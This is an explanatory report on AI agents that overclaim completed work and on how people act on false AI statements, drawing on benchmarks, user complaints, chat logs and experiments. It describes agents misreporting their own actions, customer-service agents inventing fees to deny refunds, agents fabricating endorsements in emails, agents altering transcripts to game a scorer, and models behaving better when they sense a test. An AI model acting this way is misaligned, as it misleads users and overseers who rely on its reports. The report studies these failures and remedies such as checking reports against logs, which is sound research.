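Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted defects that the agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs, so a user would be better off with delegation.

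Admissions of a gap fell from 66 to 12. Perhaps the more candid agents were also the ones that finished the job once they had help. Alternatively, the main agent may not have known what its subagents skipped, which would be a problem with claims passed from one agent to another.

### How far to trust the measure

The labels in OverclaimBench don't depend on what an agent believed or intended, or on how good its review was. An agent that lost track of what it had read gets the same label as one that set out to mislead, which suits a study of harm.

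The tasks are few, though, and deliberately demanding. The researchers developed them mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also found that simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. The figure of 54.6% therefore describes long reviews of many connected files, not agents' work in general.

An AI judge also labels the reports. When the researchers had it label each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, it gave the same label every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report made a false claim or only failed to mention the unfinished work. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be consistently harsher than a human reader.

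Counting silence about unread files as misleading is also debatable. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. A careful engineer might notice that compiling a file is different from reading it. Readers who consider such reports fair can count only the explicit false claims, which occurred in 35.9% of all runs. But the one-line rule favours the agents. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after reading 57% of the lines, and the run still counts as complete. Only 19.3% of runs covered every line that the program could track.

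Nobody acted on these reports, so the test measures p, the share of statements that are false, but does not directly measure how many people would have relied on them. One researcher's experience suggests that some might. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tests that tempt agents to cheat. The automatic graders marked some runs as cheating, but after skimming what the model had written, peralice thought the graders had a bug. In fact, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. The graders' warning was correct, and peralice nearly believed the model's account instead, despite looking for cheating.

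### Training that rewards apparent completion

False reports of completed work date back at least to the first widely used reasoning models. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no way to run any. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

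Suppose a grader sees only the final report. It gives 1 point to a review that seems complete and 0.6 to one that admits a gap, and takes away all the points if it catches a false claim. Claiming completeness then pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Reading 240 proofs is a lot of work and claiming to have read them takes one sentence, so training of this kind will tend to favour the sentence. (The numbers are invented.)

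*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* also considers a second explanation, in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from reporting it. A model that had learned only to report completion would show no problem until it was given a long, tedious task. The first explanation suggests showing graders the transcript, while the second suggests adding long, tedious tasks to training. The study did not test either explanation, but it found that within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

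OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting they could not do them. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, released after that change, were misleading in 205 of their 219 incomplete runs (93.6%), compared with 75.1% for the other nine models.

These results do not show that the training failed. Admitting that a tool is broken is different from admitting to having stopped reading after 136 files, and nobody has run o3 on these tasks for comparison. In their incomplete runs, the GPT-5.6 models made explicit false claims slightly less often than the other models (48.4% against 54.6%), but were much more often silent about whether they had finished (45.2% against 20.5%). The training may have discouraged false statements without doing much to encourage disclosure, though differences between the companies' command-line programs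 could also explain some of the pattern.

### Developers' own figures

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and faults, now cover false claims of completion. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 card lists the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and may use different definitions of dishonesty. But a company that chose Fable 5 for large code reviews because of the 4.6% figure could get misleading reports far more often than it expected.

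OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the kinds of misbehaviour it found in coding work. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so false claims of completion could have fallen by more than half or by much less. In OverclaimBench, an external test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened all the files, and 34 of its 40 reports were misleading.

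Progress from one model to the next is uneven. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a deploying company's instructions to state things it knows to be false. Fable 5.2 followed in November. After a couple of days of testing, peralice tentatively thinks it overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers, has sections on turns that end before the work is done and on final reports, so the company evidently expects customers to have problems with both.

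The newest models are also harder to test because they may behave better when they think they are being tested. In one of peralice's set-ups, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic has published little on the direction or size of the effect. If models are more candid when tested, the honesty scores in system cards are too favourable.

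### Invented obstacles in customer service

The agents in OverclaimBench had no stated reason to mislead anyone, but a customer-service agent may have one, because the company that deploys it can save money when a customer gives up. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) tests agents in this situation. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, covers refunds, security deposits, cancellations, insurance claims and four other areas. A law or a published company policy determines the correct outcome in each case.

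Each case begins with a neutral question to the model, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to the original card. If the model answers correctly, it plays the company's agent in a conversation with a simulated customer. In the main version, its private instructions give a business reason to prefer a different outcome, such as store credit, and do not mention lying. A judge model then looks for false denials of what the customer is owed and for invented fees, deadlines, required steps or system limits.

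Agents made such false claims in about a quarter of the scored conversations across 18 models. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made none, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of its conversations. When the instructions told agents to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69%. Without the business incentive, the rate was at most 2.1% for every model for which the researchers report it.

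Made-up company rules were the most common form of deception in five of the eight areas. In one conversation where it was told to deceive, Gemini 2.5 Flash hid a free recall repair from a car owner and invented a parts shortage, which steered the owner towards a paid repair. A customer who believes in the shortage loses money by not insisting on the free repair.

The simulated customers started with different levels of trust in the agent. The 11 models that made false claims most often did so about 38% of the time, and the customer's trust hardly changed that rate. But the share of those claims that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. Success usually meant that the customer did not see through the claim and went without what they were owed. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7 successful deceptions per 100 conversations with distrustful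 customers and 22 with trusting ones. Another language model played the customers, following the researchers' rules about when to check a claim, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The researchers call these statements lies because the model had just given the right answer to the neutral question. That answer shows that the model knew what the customer was owed, but not whether it knew that a particular fee did not exist. In a subset of 15 models, the agent told the customer at some point about the option they were owed in about a third of the conversations with a false claim. Excluding those conversations lowers the rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

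Comparing results with and without the incentive is more useful than asking whether a made-up fee is a lie, because a company can change the incentive. A company that tells its agent to favour store credit should expect some models to invent reasons for it, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

### Checking the report against the transcript

OverclaimBench suggests a remedy for false reports of completed work. A program can count the opened files without an AI judge, so a product could print the count beside the agent's report. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 wrote "I read the full service source", but the count would have shown the user that it had opened 41 of 100 files. It missed all four planted defects. Users of coding agents complain of the same behaviour in everyday work, so there would be demand for such a check.

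The researchers recommend comparing agents' reports with transcripts to evaluate models and training methods. They did not measure whether users would act differently if they saw the results. Seeing the results would at least give users evidence that doesn't come from the agent, which Allan Brooks lacked when he asked ChatGPT to prove that it had reported itself.

The check works only if software outside the agent's control keeps the log, so that the agent cannot alter it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some of them expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and experimented with altering them. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

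An agent can also easily satisfy a count without doing the work. If developers rewarded agents for opening every file, an agent could pass by fetching one line from each. Measuring the share of lines read would make this harder, but as the faulty proof showed, a model can have every line in its context and still describe a check it didn't do.

### Trying to refute an action before taking it

Another approach tries to prevent the mistakes that an agent might later misreport. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a wrong action can pass every check that looks for reasons in its favour. In the paper's example, an agent has to split a dinner bill among those who attended. It confirms the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

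Their method, BlackSwan, holds back any action that would change something and takes the agent through three steps:

1. The agent states what the action should achieve, for example that everyone who came to dinner will receive a request for an equal share.
2. It writes down specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as that someone on the guest list stayed at home.
3. It looks for evidence of each one, using only actions that change nothing, such as reading messages. If it confirms any of them, it drops the action and drafts another.

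Oh and colleagues tested a checking method called BlackSwan on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. On AppWorld's harder set of 417 tasks, the same underlying model completed 58.4% with no checking, 69.8% with the best rival method and 84.7% with BlackSwan. In a separate comparison, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, asking how an action could be wrong raised completion from 76.0% to 81.6% if the agent had to finalize its list of suspicions before looking at any evidence. The question made almost no difference (72.7% against 72.6%) if the agent could form its suspicions while checking, probably because it then chose ones that were easy to dismiss.

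BlackSwan checks an agent's actions, not its final report. The check most relevant to false claims of completion is the one on the action that ends a task. BlackSwan rejected that action in 20.7% of the tasks that ultimately failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded, so it let the final action through in about four out of five failed tasks. The rival method rejected the final action less often in failed tasks (1.8%) than in successful ones (4.1%). On three of the four models tested, agents using BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as agents without checks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

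Agents that fail less often have fewer occasions to make a false report. The delegation experiment gives reason for caution, though, because agents were no more candid than before about the reviews they still left incomplete. Agents could also apply the same procedure to the report itself. Before writing "I have read all 221 files", an agent would first have to suspect that it had left one unopened, then check the transcript to find it.

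## What is seen in deployed systems

In everyday use, nobody compares an agent's report with a list of the files it opened, and the person who receives the report is often the only one who might doubt it. Researchers who study deployed systems therefore rely on records such as user complaints, corrections typed into a chat, survey answers and saved conversations. These records can show whether someone acted on a false statement, which the tests of agents could not, but many of them exist only because a user noticed a problem.

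### Complaints on Reddit

*Babysitting AI Agents*, a study by researchers from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, draws on 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 failures, as some described more than one. Four of the study's 23 types of failure involve misreporting.

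| What the agent misreported | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Its environment, such as whether a file exists | 213 | 3.2% |
| The tools it has | 204 | 3.1% |
| References, such as what a cited source contains | 52 | 0.8% |

The third row includes agents that denied having tools they did have. One told its user that it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. This is the reverse of a claimed action, and a user who believes it will probably just send the email by hand.

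These percentages are shares of complaints, so the 10.3% figure doesn't mean that agents misreport one action in ten or that one user in ten has had the problem. Nobody knows how many tasks these users gave their agents, and people rarely post about an agent that reported its work correctly. The share also depends on how common other complaints are. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without making progress. If developers fixed that problem completely, misreported actions would rise to about 12% of complaints even if the number of false reports stayed the same.

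The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents and found almost no relation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Leaks of private information made up 2.5%, but only one person in 14 had experienced one. People presumably find leaks alarming enough to post about but tolerate the flattery.

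### What experienced users notice and check

Nearly half of the 73 participants worked in software engineering and about a third in research. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. In one scenario, which the researchers based on real complaints, an agent reports that it has created a document and updated three files, but the document is empty and the files are unchanged. The user redoes the work and then has to recheck every other success message from that session.

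Participants expected the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Bypassing security controls had the highest average severity, 4.24. Misreported actions were also rated severe and hard to notice, while misreported tools averaged only 1.83 for severity. If these ratings are right, people notice the most severe failures least often, so the expected-harm formula understates the loss. But the two ratings may not be independent. People may judge a failure to be severe partly because they imagine finding out about it too late.

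Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who had not experienced it but found it plausible. Everyone in the first group had noticed the failure at least once, so it is no surprise that they thought it noticeable. Someone whose agent misreported an action, and who never found out, would have told the researchers that it had not happened to them. The ratings therefore may not show that these failures are less bad than they sound.

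The researchers also asked what participants would do about each failure in the longer term. Changing the agent's instructions was the most common answer overall, at 36% among those who had experienced the failure. For misreporting, people turned to checking the work by hand. One participant, whose agent had changed more than asked, discarded the changes and redid the fix, and now reviews the record of changes before accepting any, "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". Better instructions may make false reports less common, but only checking the work can catch those that still occur.

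These answers are self-reports from frequent users who had just read about a failure, so they probably overstate how much people check in general. Poor recall is another problem for any survey on the subject. Before seeing the scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Accepting an answer and moving on is much less memorable than deciding to check it, so people will probably underestimate how often they rely on AI output without checking it.

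### Corrections in coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, which the projects' developers had made public. They counted an episode of misalignment whenever a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

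The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Typically it said that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had not. The share was higher in command-line programs (26.66%), where developers tend to give the agent larger tasks, than in code editors (20.36%).

This is also a share of problems, not of sessions. The 3,640 episodes came from at most 17.7% of the sessions, and surely from fewer, since some sessions must have contained more than one. The true rate of false reports could still be higher, because Tang and colleagues counted a false report only if the developer objected to it. OverclaimBench didn't depend on users' objections, and more than half of the runs on its long, tedious tasks were misleading.

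Most of the damage was minor. Across all kinds of misalignment, 90.50% of episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust, and 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. However, these are the failures that developers caught. A false "deployment succeeded" message does little harm if the developer objects a minute later, but it could do a lot if nobody checks the site for a week. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% and unprompted in only 2.99%. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers' corrections will keep limiting the damage as agents do longer jobs with less supervision.

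Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per developer message, but a larger share of it involved false self-reports. False reports could still have become less frequent. For example, if episodes drop from 100 to 60 and false reports from 20 to 15, the share rises from 20% to 25%. When the researchers analysed code editors and command-line programs separately, the increase in the share was not statistically significant in either, so the growing use of command-line programs may explain part of it.

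Developers seem to read much of what coding agents produce. Tang and colleagues cite a study of command-line sessions by Baumann and colleagues, in which users pushed back in 41% of turns and only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the finished work. In the other 59% of turns, the developer may have checked the output and found it fine, or may not have looked.

### Emails from the AI Village

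A false statement can also reach people who never chose to use an AI system. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents built on models from several companies pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and internet access. Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote a benefits eligibility checker and a daily puzzle game that the agents had created. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, such as testimonials from teachers who did not exist. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

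One charity, Heifer International, replied, and two of its representatives each turned down the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, and the agents made the claim stronger as they wrote to other charities. In one email, they said that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually described it as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally", although the rejection was in its own notes. AI Digest mentions no reply from any journalist.

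So N was large and p was high, but there is no sign that any recipient acted on the claims. This was partly luck, since an agent better at finding real addresses would have reached ten times as many people with the same made-up claims. Recipients also had little reason to trust an unsolicited email, and a charity tempted by the endorsement could have checked with Heifer. The emails may still have done harm, since people spent time reading them and Heifer's name appeared on a product it had rejected. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

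Other agents sent far fewer emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven accurate ones, and GPT-5 wrote seven that contained invented claims similar to Claude's. These are too few emails to compare the models.

AI Digest could trace these claims because it has the agents' messages, notes and reasoning. Members of the public also follow the project, and when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online shop, one of them wrote to point out that none of this had happened. Very few people who use an agent at work have outside observers who check its claims.

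### What users did in real conversations

Conversations with chatbots sometimes show what the user did next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two outside institutions, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality that the chatbot had encouraged.

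One summary covers about 50 such cases. The users had come to believe, for example, that they were under police or intelligence surveillance, that they had uncovered a vast property fraud, or that an AI was conscious and its maker was abusing it. Some appeared to have acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. The consequences included financial losses and legal trouble. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation.

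It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the kinds of false statements listed in this report's opening table. Sharma and colleagues found that outright fabrication was rare. More often, the chatbot emphatically agreed with what the user already suspected, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what another person was secretly thinking. A chatbot that replies "CONFIRMED" to a conspiracy theory makes a false statement, but the user supplied the theory. The study has no separate category for claimed actions or empty assurances. The researchers also found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it, which can happen without any false statement.

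Accuracy alone would not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines a user who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule while talking to a chatbot that favours the user's opinions. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false beliefs less likely to spiral but did not eliminate the problem. A chatbot can still mislead by choosing only facts that support the user's theory, and checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal this.

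Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. Classification errors could also make the rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.02%. The researchers report that more than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this doesn't rule out such errors. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers use for illustration, a rate of 0.048% would mean 48,000 conversations daily, provided that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users.

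*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines far fewer people in much more detail. It analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. One label covers chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, including by implying "access, actions, or commitments" they cannot plausibly have. This is similar to claimed actions and empty assurances. A language model applied the label to 36.7% of chatbot messages, averaged across participants.

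That figure is almost certainly too high. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with the label on only 5 of the 14 messages the model had flagged. If the same proportion held throughout, the share would be about 13%, but 14 messages are far too few to establish that. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. One disputed message told the user, "I feel your feet on the Earth", which could be a false claim about a sense the chatbot lacks or a figure of speech.

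The case summaries are more informative about reliance. One user came to believe that the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them. Another, after the chatbot explained physics incorrectly, thought they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. A third believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events outside the chat. In the other cases, the logs tend to show a belief and a plan, but not whether the user carried it out. Everyone in the study had reported harm or come to attention because of it, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

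Most of the conversations whose model is known were with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models by giving them 677 conversation histories, taken from the transcripts of 18 people who had been through such spirals, and comparing their replies with the original ones. The newer models still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals. No user was there to act on the new replies, so the test measures only the chatbots' behaviour.

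### False statements that nobody notices

Users who never notice a false statement don't complain about it, correct it or report it in a survey. In the gaming example, a user who believes that the safety team has the report does not post about it on Reddit. Such users may even rate the conversation positively. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the average conversation.

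Each method has its own condition for counting a false statement.

| Source | When a false statement counts | What it can show about the user's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | A user notices it and posts about it | Whatever the user chooses to tell |
| Survey of 73 users | A participant noticed it and recognises it in a scenario | What participants say they do |
| Coding sessions | The developer objects in the chat | The objection and sometimes the repair |
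| AI Village emails | AI Digest or a follower spots it | Any reply from the recipient |
| Claude.ai conversations | A classifier finds signs of it in the text | What the user mentions in the same conversation |
| Logs of delusional spirals | Someone recognises the harm and shares the log | Plans, and some events that journalists confirmed |

Complaints can badly misrepresent how common each type of failure is, because users notice some types more easily than others. Suppose agents falsely claim to have finished a job 1,000 times and get stuck in a loop 1,000 times. Users report half of the loops, because they can see them, and 5% of the false claims. The false claims then make up 50 of 550 complaints, or 9%, although they are half of the failures.

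Trends in complaints can mislead in the same way. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 false reports, and users catch and complain about half of them. Its successor makes 800, but users trust it more and catch only a quarter. Complaints fall by 60%, from 500 to 200, while undetected false reports rise from 500 to 600. (Both sets of numbers are invented.) A developer who tracked only complaints would think the new agent was much better.

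Researchers who read logs can find falsehoods that users missed, but only if the log contains the evidence, such as tool calls. The reviewers in Moore and colleagues' study judged each message from its text and the three messages before it, so they had to decide whether a claimed ability was plausible without being able to check it.

An audit of randomly chosen sessions would avoid much of this problem. Reviewers would check every claim in each session against the record of tool calls, whether or not the user had objected. The logs that Tang and colleagues used include such records, so audits of coding agents could start with existing data.

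Reviewers miss some false claims, but comparing the lists of two reviewers who work separately gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one finds 60 false claims in a set of sessions, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's claims, which suggests that the second reviewer's 50 are about half of all the false claims, for a total of about 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. The method assumes that the claims one reviewer catches are no easier than average for the other to catch. In practice both will tend to miss the same subtle claims, so the estimate will be too low.

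Even a perfect audit would show only that a statement was false, not whether the user acted on it. To learn that, someone would have to ask the user before they forgot the exchange.

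## Experiments on how people respond to false AI statements

Experiments record how people respond to false AI statements in real time. In the basic design, researchers give some people correct AI advice and others deliberately wrong advice on the same questions, then count how many follow it. Ideally, another group answers without AI, which shows how many people would have got the questions wrong anyway.

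### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. The same person can do both. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone, then sees an AI system's answers, which differ from theirs on 40 questions. The AI is right on 30 of those and the person on 10. If the person keeps their own wrong answer on 15 of the 30, the rate of underreliance is 50%. If they switch to the AI's wrong answer on 4 of the 10, the rate of overreliance is 40%.

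This person ends with 71 right answers (60 + 15 − 4). Someone who always followed the AI would get 80 right despite overrelying 100% of the time, and someone who switched only when the AI was right would get 90. A remedy that reduces overreliance can therefore lower the number of right answers if it also makes people reject correct advice.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies during three tasks and measured how much of it reached the participants' finished work. This measure is close to what an employer would care about, but it also counts mistakes that participants might have made without the chatbot, because the study did not record what they would have answered on their own.

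### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles, and two thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

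People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People got 45.8% of the puzzles right without the chatbot, 71.0% with it set to be correct, and 31.5% with it set to be wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer on their own. The loss of 14.3 percentage points is a better measure. The chatbot cannot have misled people who never opened it, so the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles where people opened it, and amounts to about 27 points on those puzzles. So of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, perhaps 27 would otherwise have been right.

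People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. Someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to look it up later, so the extra confidence could make an error last longer.

In a second experiment with 485 people, a 30-second time limit barely changed how often they followed wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit). Time pressure mainly hurt the performance of people who rejected the advice. Across all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points less than usual.

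The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
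|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback improved every result, but they improved unaided answers the most. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice lowered scores by 11.7 points without rewards and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. Chance could easily explain the difference, since each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. People who were trying harder got more answers right on their own, so wrong advice could lower their scores further. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because participants got both or neither.

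### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of feedback. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

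When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistant to trust, following the helpful one 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they did not see the correct answers, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one, which had always been wrong, 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in this second condition.

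The likely reason is that participants had only their own opinions to judge the assistant by. The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about what they would get by guessing. A person who is right half the time will disagree with an assistant that is always right as often as with one that is always wrong. The same problem arises whenever users ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which is a common reason for using one.

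A record of being right can make an AI's later false claims more persuasive. In the first experiment, 24 people had a helpful assistant that argued for a false answer in the last conversation. On average, they moved about 46 points towards its position on the confidence scale, as far as people with helpful assistants moved overall. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a record of being right helped the AI advisers more.

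Interactive conversations were also much more persuasive than a hint such as "The correct answer is A", and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when participants had been very confident in their first answer, which suggests that discussion does not reliably expose false claims.

### Medical advice with planted errors

Doctors can follow bad advice from AI despite their medical expertise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

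The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

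The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine two losses. Physicians with flawed recommendations missed the help that correct ones would have given, and some may also have abandoned diagnoses they would have reached alone. Only the second loss counts as harm compared with using no AI. Shaw and Nave's first experiment did include a group without AI, and there the second loss made up about a third of the gap between correct and wrong advice.

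### Medical advice with natural errors

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants decided what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the researchers planted no errors in the chatbots' answers. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

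When given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the group without chatbots. The chatbot users were right about what to do in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the other group.

Some of the loss came from users' first messages, which left out important symptoms in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of all conversations, so many users received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

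Overreliance and underreliance are hard to tell apart here, because a user who receives one right and two wrong suggestions can fail by trusting the wrong ones or by ignoring the right one. False advice also appeared unprompted. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

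### Explanations and expertise

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI system's wrong answers by revealing the faulty reasoning behind them. In the study, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only its prediction and stated confidence, while others also saw a heat map of the image, similar photographs or a written explanation from a language model.

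The written explanations had the largest effect on people's accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 points with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with a written explanation and 14.6 points without one.

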